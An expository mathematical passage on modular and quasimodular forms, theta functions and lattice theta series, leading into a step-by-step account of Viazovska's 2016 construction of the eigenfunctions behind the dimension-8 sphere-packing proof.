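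The count also shows that there are no nonzero forms of negative weight and that the only forms of weight 0 are constants. There are no nonzero forms of weight 2 either, because their zeros would have to add up to 1/6, which is impossible with wholes, halves and thirds. The space of forms has dimension 1 in weights 4, 6, 8 and 10, and dimension 2 in weight 12.

### E4, E6 and Δ

The standard examples are the Eisenstein series. For an even k ≥ 4, add up (cz + d)⁻ᵏ over all pairs of integers (c, d) other than (0, 0), and scale the result so that its q-series starts with 1. Replacing z by z + 1 turns cz + d into cz + (c + d), which only reorders the pairs. Replacing z by −1/z turns it into (dz − c)/z, which reorders them again and brings out the factor zᵏ. The sum is therefore a modular form of weight k. The first two are

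E4 = 1 + 240 Σ σ₃(n)qⁿ = 1 + 240q + 2160q² + 6720q³ + …

E6 = 1 − 504 Σ σ₅(n)qⁿ = 1 − 504q − 16632q² − 122976q³ − …

where the sums run over n ≥ 1 and σ_m(n) is the sum of the m-th powers of the divisors of n. The notation is unfortunate, since E4 and E6 are functions while E8 is a lattice. The factors 240 and −504 are −2k/B_k, where B_k is the k-th Bernoulli number, which is how the numbers in Miller's hint enter the theory.

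The rule for −1/z determines some values of modular forms. Since −1/i = i, the rule for E6 at z = i gives E6(i) = i⁶E6(i) = −E6(i), so E6(i) = 0.

As an example of a proof by coefficients, take the square of E4. It has weight 8 and starts with 1, and so does the Eisenstein series of weight 8, which is 1 + 480 Σ σ₇(n)qⁿ. The dimension is 1, so the two are equal. Comparing the coefficients of qⁿ gives

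σ₃(1)σ₃(n−1) + σ₃(2)σ₃(n−2) + … + σ₃(n−1)σ₃(1) = (σ₇(n) − σ₃(n))/120

for every n ≥ 2, an identity about divisors that, as Zagier remarks, is not easy to prove directly. In fact every modular form is a polynomial in E4 and E6.

The smallest weight with room for two independent forms is 12, where E4³ = 1 + 720q + … and E6² = 1 − 1008q + …. Their difference starts with 1728q, and dividing by 1728 gives the discriminant

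Δ = (E4³ − E6²)/1728 = q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1472q⁴ + …

A form of weight 12 has exactly one zero, and Δ already has it at q = 0. So Δ has no zero anywhere in the upper half-plane. The product formula

Δ = q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…

shows the same thing, since |q| < 1 and no factor can be zero.

Dividing a modular form by Δ is therefore safe. The quotient is holomorphic in the whole upper half-plane and its weight is lower by 12. However, its q-series may begin with q⁻¹, so it need not stay bounded high up. A form whose q-series contains finitely many negative powers of q is weakly holomorphic. The best-known example has weight 0:

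j = E4³/Δ = q⁻¹ + 744 + 196884q + 21493760q² + …

The space of weakly holomorphic forms of a given weight is infinite-dimensional, since all powers of j have weight 0. But if the number of negative powers of q is known, multiplying by a power of Δ turns such a form into an ordinary one, and comparing coefficients works again. The coefficients also grow much faster, roughly like e^(4π√n) for j compared with about n³ for E4, although the series for j still converges for |q| < 1. Viazovska's function requires forms of weight 0 and below, and apart from constants these exist only if negative powers are allowed.

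### E2 and its correction terms

The same formula for k = 2 gives

E2 = 1 − 24 Σ σ₁(n)qⁿ = 1 − 24q − 72q² − 96q³ − …

This series converges, but E2 cannot be a modular form, since there are none of weight 2. The argument that worked for E4 fails because the sum of (cz + d)⁻² does not converge absolutely, so its value depends on the order of the terms, and z → −1/z changes that order. The damage is small:

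z⁻²E2(−1/z) = E2(z) − 6i/(πz).

One way to see where the extra term comes from is to differentiate the logarithm of Δ. By the product formula, Δ′/Δ = 2πi(1 − 24 Σ nqⁿ/(1 − qⁿ)), where the prime means d/dz. Expanding each fraction as a geometric series turns the bracket into E2, so Δ′/Δ = 2πi·E2. Now take logarithms in Δ(−1/z) = z¹²Δ(z) and differentiate:

z⁻²·2πi·E2(−1/z) = 12/z + 2πi·E2(z).

Dividing by 2πi gives the rule, because 12/(2πi) = −6i/π. Zagier argues in the opposite direction. He first proves the rule for E2 by slightly increasing the exponent in the sum so that the sum converges, and then letting the increase tend to zero. He then uses the rule to deduce that the product formula defines a modular form.

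At z = i the rule becomes −E2(i) = E2(i) − 6/π, so E2(i) = 3/π ≈ 0.95493. The first three terms of the q-series, with q = e^(−2π) ≈ 0.001867, give the same five digits.

Subtracting 3/(π·Im z) from E2 would remove the extra term completely, but the result would no longer be holomorphic. Viazovska's construction keeps E2 as it is and makes use of the extra term. Squaring the rule gives

z⁻⁴E2(−1/z)² = E2(z)² − (12i/(πz))·E2(z) − 36/(π²z²).

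More generally, let F = A + B·E2 + C·E2², where A, B and C are modular forms of weights k, k − 2 and k − 4, possibly weakly holomorphic. Then

z⁻ᵏF(−1/z) = F(z) − (6i/(πz))·(B(z) + 2C(z)E2(z)) − (36/(π²z²))·C(z).

If C is not zero, there are exactly two correction terms, one with 1/z and one with 1/z². F is then a quasimodular form of depth 2, where depth is the highest power of 1/z that appears. An ordinary modular form has depth 0 and E2 has depth 1. The functions F, B + 2C·E2 and C all have period 1, and the construction in dimension 8 depends on this.

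Quasimodular forms also arise from differentiation. Write D for the derivative divided by 2πi, which simply multiplies the coefficient of qⁿ by n. If f is a modular form of weight k, differentiating f(−1/z) = zᵏf(z) produces an unwanted term, which is exactly k/12 times the one that E2·f would produce. So Df − (k/12)·E2·f is a modular form of weight k + 2. For f = E4 it has weight 6 and constant term −⅓, and must therefore be −E6/3. The same method yields all three of Ramanujan's identities:

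- D E2 = (E2² − E4)/12
- D E4 = (E2·E4 − E6)/3
- D E6 = (E2·E6 − E4²)/2

Derivatives of polynomials in E2, E4 and E6 are therefore again polynomials in these three functions.

### The subgroup Γ(2) and the theta functions

Each of the 2016 proofs also needs functions with less symmetry. The group Γ(2) consists of the maps (az + b)/(cz + d) in the modular group for which a and d are odd and b and c are even. The maps z → z + 2 and z → z/(2z + 1) generate Γ(2), which contains neither z → z + 1 nor z → −1/z.

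A modular form on Γ(2) satisfies f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)ᵏf(z) for these maps only. It has period 2, so its series runs in powers of q^(1/2) = e^(πiz). It must also stay bounded high up after any substitution from the full modular group. With less symmetry there is room for more forms: the bound on the dimension rises to k/2 + 1, and in weight 2, where the full group has no forms at all, Γ(2) has two independent ones. They come from the theta functions

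- θ00(z) = Σ e^(πin²z)
- θ01(z) = Σ (−1)ⁿ e^(πin²z)
- θ10(z) = Σ e^(πi(n+½)²z)

with each sum over all integers n. Their fourth powers have weight 2, and the two basic substitutions only permute them and change signs.

| Function f(z) | f(z + 1) | z⁻²f(−1/z) |
|---|---|---|
| θ00⁴ | θ01⁴ | −θ00⁴ |
| θ01⁴ | θ00⁴ | −θ10⁴ |
| θ10⁴ | −θ10⁴ | −θ01⁴ |

The middle column follows from the definitions. Adding 1 to z multiplies the n-th term of θ00 by (−1)ⁿ, because n² and n have the same parity. In θ10 the exponent contains (n + ½)² = n² + n + ¼, where n² + n is always even, so every term is multiplied by e^(πi/4), whose fourth power is −1. The last column follows from one-dimensional Poisson summation, which turns the alternating sign (−1)ⁿ into a shift by ½ and so exchanges θ01 and θ10.

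The three fourth powers satisfy the Jacobi identity

θ01⁴ + θ10⁴ = θ00⁴.

Sphere Packing in Lean gives a short proof of the identity. Let g be the left side minus the right side. By the table, both substitutions turn g into −g, apart from the weight factor z². So g² is a modular form of weight 4 for the full group. As the imaginary part of z grows, θ00 and θ01 tend to 1 and θ10 tends to 0, so g² has constant term 0. The only modular form of weight 4 for the full group with constant term 0 is zero, so g = 0.

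The Jacobi identity also has a geometric meaning. The function θ00⁴ is the theta series of the integer lattice in four dimensions, and θ01⁴ is the same sum with a minus sign for every vector whose coordinates have an odd sum. Their difference therefore counts each odd-sum vector twice. The function θ10⁴ is the theta series of the same lattice shifted by (½, ½, ½, ½). By the identity, the shifted lattice has twice as many points at each distance from the origin as the integer lattice has odd-sum vectors. At distance 1, the numbers are 16 and 8.

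Comparing coefficients also gives

E4 = ½(θ00⁸ + θ01⁸ + θ10⁸) and Δ = (θ00·θ01·θ10)⁸/256.

Since Δ has no zeros in the upper half-plane, neither do the three theta functions, so dividing by them also introduces no poles there.

### Counting vectors in E8 and the Leech lattice

In the theta series of an even lattice, each vector x of length √(2n) contributes e^(πi|x|²z) = qⁿ, so the coefficient of qⁿ is the number of such vectors. If the lattice is also unimodular and has dimension d, its theta series is a modular form of weight d/2.

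The theta series of E8 has weight 4, and its constant term is 1 because only the zero vector has length 0. Only one modular form of weight 4 has constant term 1, so the theta series must be E4. E8 therefore has 240·σ₃(n) vectors of length √(2n) for each n ≥ 1, which gives 240 shortest vectors and 2,160 vectors of length 2.

Counting vectors in coordinates confirms the first number. D8 has 112 vectors of length √2, each with two entries ±1 and six zeros. The shifted copy has 128, each with eight entries ±½ and an even sum, so the total is 240. The formula for E4 in terms of theta functions splits in the same way, with ½(θ00⁸ + θ01⁸) as the theta series of D8 and ½θ10⁸ as that of the shifted copy.

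The Leech lattice has a theta series of weight 12, where the dimension is 2, so two coefficients settle it. The constant term is 1, and the coefficient of q is 0 because there are no vectors of length √2. E4³ starts with 1 + 720q and Δ with q, so, as de Laat and Vallentin write it, the theta series is

E4³ − 720Δ = 1 + 196560q² + 16773120q³ + …

The q² coefficient of E4³ is 3·2160 + 3·240² = 179,280, and −720Δ adds 720·24 = 17,280. The sum is 196,560, the number of shortest vectors. Slipper also writes the series using the Eisenstein series of weight 12, which gives (65520/691)·(σ₁₁(n) − τ(n)) vectors of length √(2n), where τ(n) is the coefficient of qⁿ in Δ. This count is a whole number, so the prime 691 divides σ₁₁(n) − τ(n) for every n, as Ramanujan discovered.

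Counts like these can show that an even unimodular lattice has the longest possible shortest non-zero vector for its dimension. Suppose an even unimodular lattice in dimension 24 has N vectors of length √2. Its theta series must be E4³ + (N − 720)Δ, so it has 196,560 − 24N vectors of length 2. If N = 0, it has vectors of length 2, so no such lattice has a shortest non-zero vector longer than 2. In dimension d, the squared length of the shortest non-zero vector is at most 2(⌊d/24⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/24⌋ is d/24 rounded down. Zagier sketches a proof that only finitely many lattices attain this bound. For d above roughly 163,000, a theta series that met the bound would need a negative coefficient, which is impossible because the coefficients count vectors.

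The theta series does not always identify a lattice, since the two even unimodular lattices in dimension 16 both have the theta series E4². Its coefficients, which count lattice vectors by length, also do not bound the density of other packings. The theta series of a general lattice lacks the symmetries under z → z + 1 and z → −1/z, because the squared lengths need not be whole numbers and z → −1/z leads to the theta series of the dual lattice, and a packing that is not a lattice has even less structure.

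## March 2016, dimension 8: a function equal to its own Fourier transform

The function Viazovska needs and its Fourier transform must both have certain roots, so she splits the function into two Fourier eigenfunctions. The transform multiplies one by 1 and the other by −1, which means each eigenfunction has the same roots as its transform.

Call the wanted function g, as she does, with g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1, and put

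g₊ = (g + ĝ)/2 and g₋ = (g − ĝ)/2.

Since g is radial, transforming it twice gives g again. The transform therefore leaves g₊ unchanged and turns g₋ into −g₋. These parts add up to g, and Hariharan shows that this is the only way to split g into two such parts. If g = u + v with û = u and v̂ = −v, then ĝ = u − v, so u must be g₊ and v must be g₋.

The functions g, ĝ, g₊ and g₋ all have double roots at √4, √6, √8 and so on. At √2, g has slope −√2/60 and ĝ has slope 0, so g₊ and g₋ each have a single root there with slope −√2/120. With r = |x|, Cohn and Miller's conjectured series give g₊ = 1 − (21/10)r² + … and g₋ = −(3/5)r² + ….

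Neither part can replace g on its own. The packing bound needs g ≤ 0 and ĝ ≥ 0 beyond √2, so a function equal to its own transform would have to be zero there. Viazovska therefore constructs two functions, a with eigenvalue +1 and b with eigenvalue −1, then combines them.

### Putting the roots in by hand

A Laplace transform is an easy source of eigenfunctions. It has the form

∫ p(t) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t running from 0 to ∞,

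which is a mixture of Gaussians with weights p(t). In dimension 8, the Fourier transform replaces the weight p(t) by t²p(1/t). If p(t) = ψ(it), where ψ obeys the modular rule of weight −2, then t²p(1/t) = −p(t). The mixture is then an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −1, provided the integral converges. However, this approach gives no control over the roots. As Cohn, who had once tried it, later pointed out, it uses the rule for z → −1/z but not the rule for z → z + 1.

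Viazovska keeps the Laplace transform and multiplies it by a factor that has the right roots:

sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ p(t) e^(−πr²t) dt.

Cohn describes this as inserting the roots "by brute force". The sine factor has a double root at every √(2k), but it vanishes to too high an order at r = 0 and r = √2. Near r = 0 it behaves like π²r⁴/4, so it has a root of order four there, although g₊(0) should be 1. Near r = √2 it behaves like π²(r² − 2)²/4, which gives a double root where g₊ needs a single one.

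The integral has to compensate by becoming infinite at these two points. Whether it becomes infinite there depends on how p(t) grows for large t, as the following integrals show.

| Term in p(t) | Its integral | After multiplying by sin²(πr²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| e^(2πt) | 1/(π(r² − 2)) | single root at √2 |
| t | 1/(π²r⁴) | non-zero value at 0 |
| 1 | 1/(πr²) | double root at 0 |
| t·e^(2πt) | 1/(π²(r² − 2)²) | no root at √2 |
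| t² | 2/(π³r⁶) | infinite at 0 |
| t²·e^(2πt) | 2/(π³(r² − 2)³) | infinite at √2 |

So for large t, p(t) should be a combination of e^(2πt), t and 1, plus terms that decay. The e^(2πt) term is easy, because it is q⁻¹ at z = it. The t term is harder. Slipper points out that forms built from E4 and E6 alone cannot produce it, since their weights are even and z → −1/z multiplies them by an even power of z. But E2 picks up a correction term under this map, and that term contains a single power of z.

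With such a p, the integral converges only for r > √2, so the function's values at smaller r have to come from a different formula.

### Why sin² leads to a second difference

The sine factor spoils the simple rule p(t) → t²p(1/t), so it is no longer clear which weights give eigenfunctions. To find out, write the factor in exponentials,

−4 sin²(πr²/2) = e^(−πir²) − 2 + e^(πir²),

and write the Laplace transform as an integral up the imaginary axis,

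∫ K(z) e^(πir²z) dz from 0 to i∞.

Multiplying this integral by e^(−πir²) changes e^(πir²z) to e^(πir²(z−1)). If we now rename z − 1 as z, the exponential returns to its old form, K(z) becomes K(z + 1), and the path moves one unit to the left. Multiplying by e^(πir²) moves the path one unit to the right in the same way. The product of −4 sin²(πr²/2) and the Laplace transform is therefore the sum of

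- ∫ K(z + 1) e^(πir²z) dz from −1 to −1 + i∞,
- −2 ∫ K(z) e^(πir²z) dz from 0 to i∞,
- ∫ K(z − 1) e^(πir²z) dz from 1 to 1 + i∞.

If all these integrals ran along the same path, their weights would add up to

K(z + 1) − 2K(z) + K(z − 1),

the second difference of K. It resembles a second derivative: the second difference of a constant is 0, that of z is (z + 1) − 2z + (z − 1) = 0, and that of z² is (z + 1)² − 2z² + (z − 1)² = 2. Multiplying any of these by a function of period 1 just multiplies the second difference by that function.

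If K itself had period 1, its second difference would be zero, so K cannot be a modular form for the full modular group. Slipper works out what K must satisfy instead. Let 2φ(z) be the second difference of K. It is the combined weight on the part of the imaginary axis above i. The Fourier transform, through z → −1/z, moves it to the part between 0 and i, where it becomes −2z²φ(−1/z). The weight already there is −2K(z). The two agree if

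K(z) = z²φ(−1/z),

and similar matching of the paths that start at −1 and 1 requires φ to have period 1. What remains is to find a periodic φ for which the second difference of z²φ(−1/z) is 2φ(z).

Quasimodular forms of weight 0 and depth 2 solve this equation. For such a form,

φ(−1/z) = φ(z) + A(z)/z + B(z)/z²,

where φ, A and B all have period 1. Hence K(z) = z²φ(z) + z·A(z) + B(z), and taking the second difference leaves only 2φ(z).

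### Choosing φ₀

Many quasimodular forms have weight 0 and depth 2, and the growth conditions pick one of them. Viazovska's paper states the answer without explaining how she found it, but Slipper gives a way to reach it. The form must have no poles in the upper half-plane, so a natural candidate is a numerator of weight 12 divided by Δ. The possible numerators of depth at most 2 are

αE4³ + βE6² + γE2·E4·E6 + δE2²·E4²,

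with four constants to choose. At z = it, K(z) equals −t²φ(it) + it·A(it) + B(it), so the table of integrals rules out three terms:

1. A must have no q⁻¹ term, because it would produce t·e^(2πt). This gives γ + 2δ = 0.
2. φ must have no q⁻¹ term, because it would produce t²·e^(2πt). This gives α + β + γ + δ = 0.
3. φ must have no constant term, because it would produce t². Given the previous condition, this means 720α − 1008β − 288γ + 432δ = 0.

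Substituting γ = −2δ and β = δ − α into the last equation gives 1728α = 0. So α = 0, β = δ and γ = −2δ, and the numerator is δ times a perfect square. With δ = 1, the result is

φ₀ = (E2·E4 − E6)²/Δ = 518400q + 31104000q² + 870912000q³ + …

Ramanujan's identity for D E4 gives E2·E4 − E6 = 3·D E4 = 720q + 12960q² + …. The square of this series begins with 720²q², and dividing by Δ, which begins with q, gives φ₀ the leading term 518,400q.

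The correction terms involve two companions:

φ₋₂ = E4·(E2·E4 − E6)/Δ = 720 + 203040q + 9417600q² + …

φ₋₄ = E4²/Δ = q⁻¹ + 504 + 73764q + 2695040q² + …

The subscripts are weights. All three functions have period 1, but only φ₋₄ is a modular form in the strict sense.

To find φ₀(−1/z), as in *Sphere Packing in R^8*, the detailed plan for the computer-checked proof, start with the bracket. By the rules for E2, E4 and E6, replacing z by −1/z turns E2·E4 − E6 into

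z⁶ · (E2·E4 − E6 − (6i/(πz))·E4).

Squaring this gives a factor z¹², which cancels the same factor from Δ. Multiplying out the square then gives

φ₀(−1/z) = φ₀(z) − (12i/(πz))·φ₋₂(z) − (36/(π²z²))·φ₋₄(z).

The rule can be checked at z = i, which z → −1/z leaves fixed. There it reduces to φ₋₂(i) = (3/π)·φ₋₄(i), which holds because E6(i) = 0 and E2(i) = 3/π.

Multiplying the rule by z² gives the function K whose second difference we need:

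K(z) = z²φ₀(−1/z) = z²·φ₀(z) − (12i/π)·z·φ₋₂(z) − (36/π²)·φ₋₄(z).

Because φ₀, φ₋₂ and φ₋₄ do not change when z moves by 1, we can take them out of the differences:

K(z + 1) − 2K(z) + K(z − 1)

= φ₀(z) · [(z + 1)² − 2z² + (z − 1)²]

− (12i/π) · φ₋₂(z) · [(z + 1) − 2z + (z − 1)]

− (36/π²) · φ₋₄(z) · [1 − 2 + 1]

= 2φ₀(z).

The terms with φ₋₂ and φ₋₄ disappear, including the q⁻¹ in φ₋₄ that makes K grow. What is left decays like q.

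### Shifting the paths

For r > √2, define

a(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ φ₀(−1/z) z² e^(πir²z) dz from 0 to i∞.

This is the sum of three integrals up the vertical lines that start at −1, 0 and 1. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral between two points does not change when we move the path within a region that has no holes and where the integrand is holomorphic. All three integrands are holomorphic in the upper half-plane. As Im z grows, K(z) grows no faster than e^(2π·Im z), while |e^(πir²z)| = e^(−πr²·Im z) decays faster because r² > 2. We can therefore bend the paths that start at −1 and 1 so that each first goes to i and then straight up.

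All three paths now coincide above i, where their weights combine to the second difference 2φ₀(z). Altogether, a(r) is the sum of four integrals of a weight times e^(πir²z):

| Path | Weight |
|---|---|
| from −1 to i | (z + 1)²·φ₀(−1/(z + 1)) |
| from 1 to i | (z − 1)²·φ₀(−1/(z − 1)) |
| from 0 to i | −2z²·φ₀(−1/z) |
| from i to i∞ | 2φ₀(z) |

These integrals converge for every r, including r ≤ √2. Above i, φ₀ decays like e^(−2π·Im z), so convergence there no longer depends on the Gaussian. The other paths have finite length, and convergence could fail only at their endpoints −1, 1 and 0. As z approaches 0 down the imaginary axis, −1/z moves up the half-plane and φ₀(−1/z) tends to zero extremely fast. The same happens at −1 and 1 after a shift.

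Viazovska defines a by the four-integral formula and then derives the version with the sine. Either formula could define a for r > √2, but the four integrals define it for all r from the start.

Viazovska does not say which curves join −1 and 1 to i. Slipper uses quarter circles, which the map z → −1/z swaps. Hariharan compares these with straight lines and with paths that go up and then across, and notes that all three give the same integrals. The Lean version uses the paths that go up and then across, which suit the forms of Cauchy's theorem available in Lean.

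### The Fourier transform exchanges the integrals

The four integrals depend on x only through the Gaussian e^(πi|x|²z), whose Fourier transform in dimension 8 is z⁻⁴e^(πi|y|²(−1/z)). The double integrals converge absolutely, so we can transform each Gaussian inside its integral. Substituting w = −1/z gives z⁻⁴ = w⁴ and dz = dw/w², so every integral gains a factor w², and the exponential becomes e^(πi|y|²w).

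Take the path from −1 to i. Since w = 1 when z = −1, and w = i when z = i, the new path runs from 1 to i. In the weight,

z + 1 = (w − 1)/w and −1/(z + 1) = −w/(w − 1) = −1 − 1/(w − 1).

Because φ₀ has period 1, we can drop the −1 in its argument. The factor w² cancels the denominator of (z + 1)² = (w − 1)²/w², and the weight becomes

(w − 1)²·φ₀(−1/(w − 1)).

This is the table's weight for the path from 1 to i. The same calculation with the signs reversed turns the integral from 1 to i into the one from −1 to i.

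On the path from 0 to i, w runs from i∞ down to i. The weight −2z²·φ₀(−1/z) becomes −2w⁻²·φ₀(w), and the extra w² leaves −2φ₀(w). Reversing the direction of the path changes the sign, so the result is the integral of 2φ₀(w) from i to i∞. In the opposite direction, the integral from i to i∞ becomes

2 ∫ w²·φ₀(−1/w) e^(πi|y|²w) dw from i to 0,

which is the integral from 0 to i with its weight −2w²·φ₀(−1/w). The Fourier transform has only exchanged the integrals in pairs, so their sum is unchanged and â = a.

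This step uses only the periodicity of φ₀. The correction terms of E2 matter earlier, when the sine formula is rewritten as four integrals. Replacing φ₀ in the four integrals with any other function of period 1 that decays fast enough would also give an eigenfunction, but it generally wouldn't have the double roots.

### How fast a decays

The proof that a is a Schwartz function rests on a bound for φ₀. The quotient φ₀/q is a power series in q that converges for |q| < 1. It is therefore bounded for |q| ≤ e^(−π), so some constant C satisfies

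|φ₀(z)| ≤ C·e^(−2π·Im z) whenever Im z ≥ ½.

The path from −1 up to −1 + i and then across to i makes the estimate easy. On the vertical piece, z = −1 + is with s between 0 and 1. The weight has size s²·|φ₀(i/s)| ≤ C·e^(−2π/s), and the exponential has size e^(−πr²s). Their product is at most

C·e^(−π(2/s + r²s)).

As s approaches 0, the Gaussian tends to 1, but φ₀ becomes tiny. For larger s, the decay in r comes from the Gaussian. The sum 2/s + r²s is at least 2√2·r, because the square of √(2/s) − r√s cannot be negative, so the product is at most C·e^(−2√2πr). On the horizontal piece, Im z = 1, so the exponential has size e^(−πr²), and the weight stays bounded.

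The same estimates work for the paths from 1 and from 0. Above i, the integral is at most a constant times e^(−π(r² + 2)). So |a(r)| is at most a constant times e^(−2√2πr), which decays faster than any power of r. Differentiating a only introduces powers of r and z into the integrals, which do not affect the argument.

Viazovska's bound contains a Bessel function with the same exponential rate. She gets the bound on φ₀ by showing that the n-th coefficient of φ₀ is at most 2e^(4π√n). Slipper replaces the Bessel function with elementary integrals and proves a coefficient bound of the same type without the analytic machinery she cites. He first notes that the coefficients c(n) of φ₀ are all positive, because those of D E4 and 1/Δ are, so each term c(n)e^(−2πnt) is at most φ₀(it). For small t, φ₀(it) grows at most like e^(2π/t) by the rule for −1/z. Choosing t = 1/√n then bounds c(n) by a constant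 times e^(4π√n).

### The values at 0 and √2

The four integrals define a everywhere, but they do not show its roots. The sine formula shows them only for r > √2. To extend it, set z = it:

a(r) = 4i·sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ t²φ₀(i/t) e^(−πr²t) dt from 0 to ∞.

The rule for φ₀(−1/z) gives

t²φ₀(i/t) = t²φ₀(it) − (12/π)·t·φ₋₂(it) + (36/π²)·φ₋₄(it).

For large t, only the first terms of the q-series matter. The q⁻¹ and 504 in φ₋₄ and the 720 in φ₋₂ give

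t²φ₀(i/t) = (36/π²)e^(2πt) − (8640/π)t + 18144/π² + R(t),

where the remainder R(t) is at most a constant times t²e^(−2πt) for large t. Integrating the growing terms separately, as in the table of integrals, gives

a(r) = 4i·sin²(πr²/2) · [ 36/(π³(r² − 2)) − 8640/(π³r⁴) + 18144/(π³r²) + ∫ R(t)e^(−πr²t) dt ].

The remaining integral converges for all real r. We derived this formula for r > √2, but the roots of the sine factor cancel the poles in the bracket, so both sides are analytic for r ≥ 0. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the formula holds for every r ≥ 0, with the values at 0 and √2 taken as limits.

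At r = 0, the term with r⁴ in the denominator exactly cancels the fourth-order root of the sine factor:

a(0) = 4i · (π²/4) · (−8640/π³) = −8640i/π.

The term with r² in the denominator supplies the next coefficient, (18144i/π)r². Dividing by a(0) gives

a(r)/a(0) = 1 − (21/10)r² + …,

in agreement with Cohn and Miller's numerical conjecture. The construction also explains why this coefficient is rational: it is a ratio of coefficients of q-series, and the powers of π cancel. The coefficient of r⁴ also involves the integral of R(t), so there is no reason to expect a familiar number.

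At r = √2, the first term in the bracket has a simple pole, which cancels one of the two roots of the sine factor. Near this point

a(r) ≈ 4i · (π²/4)(r² − 2)² · 36/(π³(r² − 2)) = (36i/π)(r² − 2),

so a(√2) = 0 and a′(√2) = 72√2·i/π. Dividing by a(0) gives a slope of −√2/120, as required of g₊. Poisson summation over E8 confirms this. Applied to a, the stretching argument that gave the slope of the magic function yields 2 · 240 · √2 · a′(√2) = −8a(0), and both sides equal 69120i/π.

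At √4, √6, √8 and so on, the bracket is finite, so the double roots of the sine factor remain. There are no other roots beyond √2, because φ₀(i/t) is positive for every t > 0, which makes the integral in the sine formula positive.

The values of a are purely imaginary, a choice Viazovska makes to simplify her calculations. Dividing by a(0) gives the real function g₊ = a/a(0) = (πi/8640)·a, which equals 1 at the origin. For r > √2, g₊ is negative except at its double roots, so it has the sign required of g there. But ĝ = g₊ − g₋ must be nonnegative, so g₋ must satisfy g₋ ≤ g₊ ≤ 0 at every r > √2.

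## March 2016, dimension 8: the second function and the finished proof

The function a supplies g₊. Viazovska gets the other part, g₋, from a second function b, which has the same sine factor and paths of integration as a. She constructs b from an ordinary modular form and does not need E2.

### The same equations with a sign reversed

As before, start from

b(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ K(z) e^(πir²z) dz from 0 to i∞

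and bend the paths so that they meet at i. The weight is then K(z + 1) on the path from −1 to i, K(z − 1) from 1 to i, −2K(z) from 0 to i, and the second difference of K from i to i∞. The Fourier transform exchanges these paths in pairs. For a, each weight had to turn into the one already on the other path. For b, it must turn into minus that weight. Slipper works out what this requires of K. With φ(z) = z²K(−1/z), the conditions are

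- K(z + 1) − 2K(z) + K(z − 1) = −2φ(z),
- φ(z + 1) = −φ(z).

The conditions for a were the same except that both minus signs on the right were plus signs.

By the second condition, φ has period 2 and its series contains only odd powers of q^(1/2). For the first, suppose that K also has period 2. Then K(z − 1) = K(z + 1), and the condition becomes

K(z) = K(z + 1) + φ(z).

This equation contains no powers of z. In the construction of a, K was a sum of periodic functions multiplied by z², z and 1, which only the correction terms of E2 could produce. Here a function of period 2 is enough. K can't have period 1, because φ would then be zero, so it can't be a modular form for the full modular group. The group Γ(2) is the natural next choice.

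The roots of g₋ do not require E2 either. A term linear in t in K(it) would make b(0) non-zero, but g₋(0) = 0. For large t, K(it) should be a combination of e^(2πt) and 1, plus terms that decay.

Slipper looks for K among quotients of weight −2 with denominator Δ. The numerator then has weight 10, so it is a polynomial of degree 5 in θ00⁴ and θ01⁴, with six unknown coefficients. The two conditions leave two of them free. One more restriction comes from the term q^(−1/2), which equals e^(πt) at z = it. Its integral is 1/(π(r² − 1)), which is infinite at r = 1, and the sine factor equals 1 there and can't cancel it. Removing this term leaves a single function up to scale:

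K = (5θ00⁸θ01¹² − 5θ00⁴θ01¹⁶ + 2θ01²⁰)/(2Δ).

### h and the three forms ψI, ψT and ψS

Viazovska arrives at the same function from a simpler one,

h = 128(θ00⁴ + θ01⁴)/θ10⁸ = q⁻¹ + 16 − 132q + 640q² − …

This is a weakly holomorphic form of weight −2. It has more symmetry than Γ(2) demands, since it has period 1. The substitution z → −1/z does change it, and following it through both basic substitutions produces two more quotients:

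u = 128(θ00⁴ + θ10⁴)/θ01⁸ and v = 128(θ01⁴ − θ10⁴)/θ00⁸.

The rules for the fourth powers of the theta functions give

| Function f(z) | f(z + 1) | z²f(−1/z) |
|---|---|---|
| h | h | −u |
| u | v | −h |
| v | u | v |

For example, z → −1/z turns θ00⁴ + θ01⁴ into −z²(θ00⁴ + θ10⁴) and θ10⁸ into z⁴θ01⁸. Multiplying the quotient by z² cancels all powers of z and leaves −u.

Viazovska's three forms are ψI, its translate ψT(z) = ψI(z + 1), and ψS(z) = z²ψI(−1/z). In terms of h, u and v they are

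- ψI = h + v = q⁻¹ + 144 − 5120q^(1/2) + 70524q − …
- ψT = h + u = q⁻¹ + 144 + 5120q^(1/2) + 70524q + …
- ψS = v − u = −10240q^(1/2) − 1253376q^(3/2) − …

The identity she needs is now immediate:

ψT + ψS = (h + u) + (v − u) = h + v = ψI.

This is the equation K(z) = K(z + 1) + φ(z), with K = ψI and φ = ψS. Viazovska proves it by checking which combinations of the two substitutions leave h unchanged, without writing out the quotients.

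Putting h + v over a common denominator and using the Jacobi identity gives Slipper's formula for K. The same identity also puts it in a form that de Laat and Vallentin use, apart from a factor of 2:

ψI = θ01¹²·(5θ10⁸ + 5θ10⁴θ01⁴ + 2θ01⁸)/(2Δ).

On the imaginary axis the theta functions are real and non-zero, and Δ is positive. Every term in this quotient is therefore positive, so ψI(it) > 0 for all t > 0.

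### The function b and its eigenvalue

Viazovska defines b(r) for every r as the sum of four integrals of a weight times e^(πir²z):

| Path | Weight |
|---|---|
| from −1 to i | ψT(z) |
| from 1 to i | ψT(z) |
| from 0 to i | −2ψI(z) |
| from i to i∞ | −2ψS(z) |

For r > √2, the sum of the four integrals agrees with the sine formula with K = ψI. Bending the three vertical paths gives the part above i a combined weight of 2ψT − 2ψI, which equals −2ψS by the identity ψT + ψS = ψI. The q⁻¹ terms that make ψT and ψI grow cancel, and ψS decays like e^(−π·Im z), so the four integrals also converge for smaller r.

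To find the Fourier transform, transform the Gaussian in each integral and substitute w = −1/z. As in the calculation for a, a weight f(z) becomes w²f(−1/w). The table for h, u and v gives

z²ψT(−1/z) = −ψT(z), z²ψI(−1/z) = ψS(z), z²ψS(−1/z) = ψI(z).

The first integral in the definition, from −1 to i, becomes an integral from 1 to i with weight −ψT, which is minus the second integral. In the same way, the second becomes minus the first. In the third integral, from 0 to i, the weight −2ψI becomes −2ψS, and w runs from i∞ down to i. Reversing the direction gives weight 2ψS from i to i∞, which is minus the fourth integral. Likewise, the fourth becomes minus the third, so b̂ = −b.

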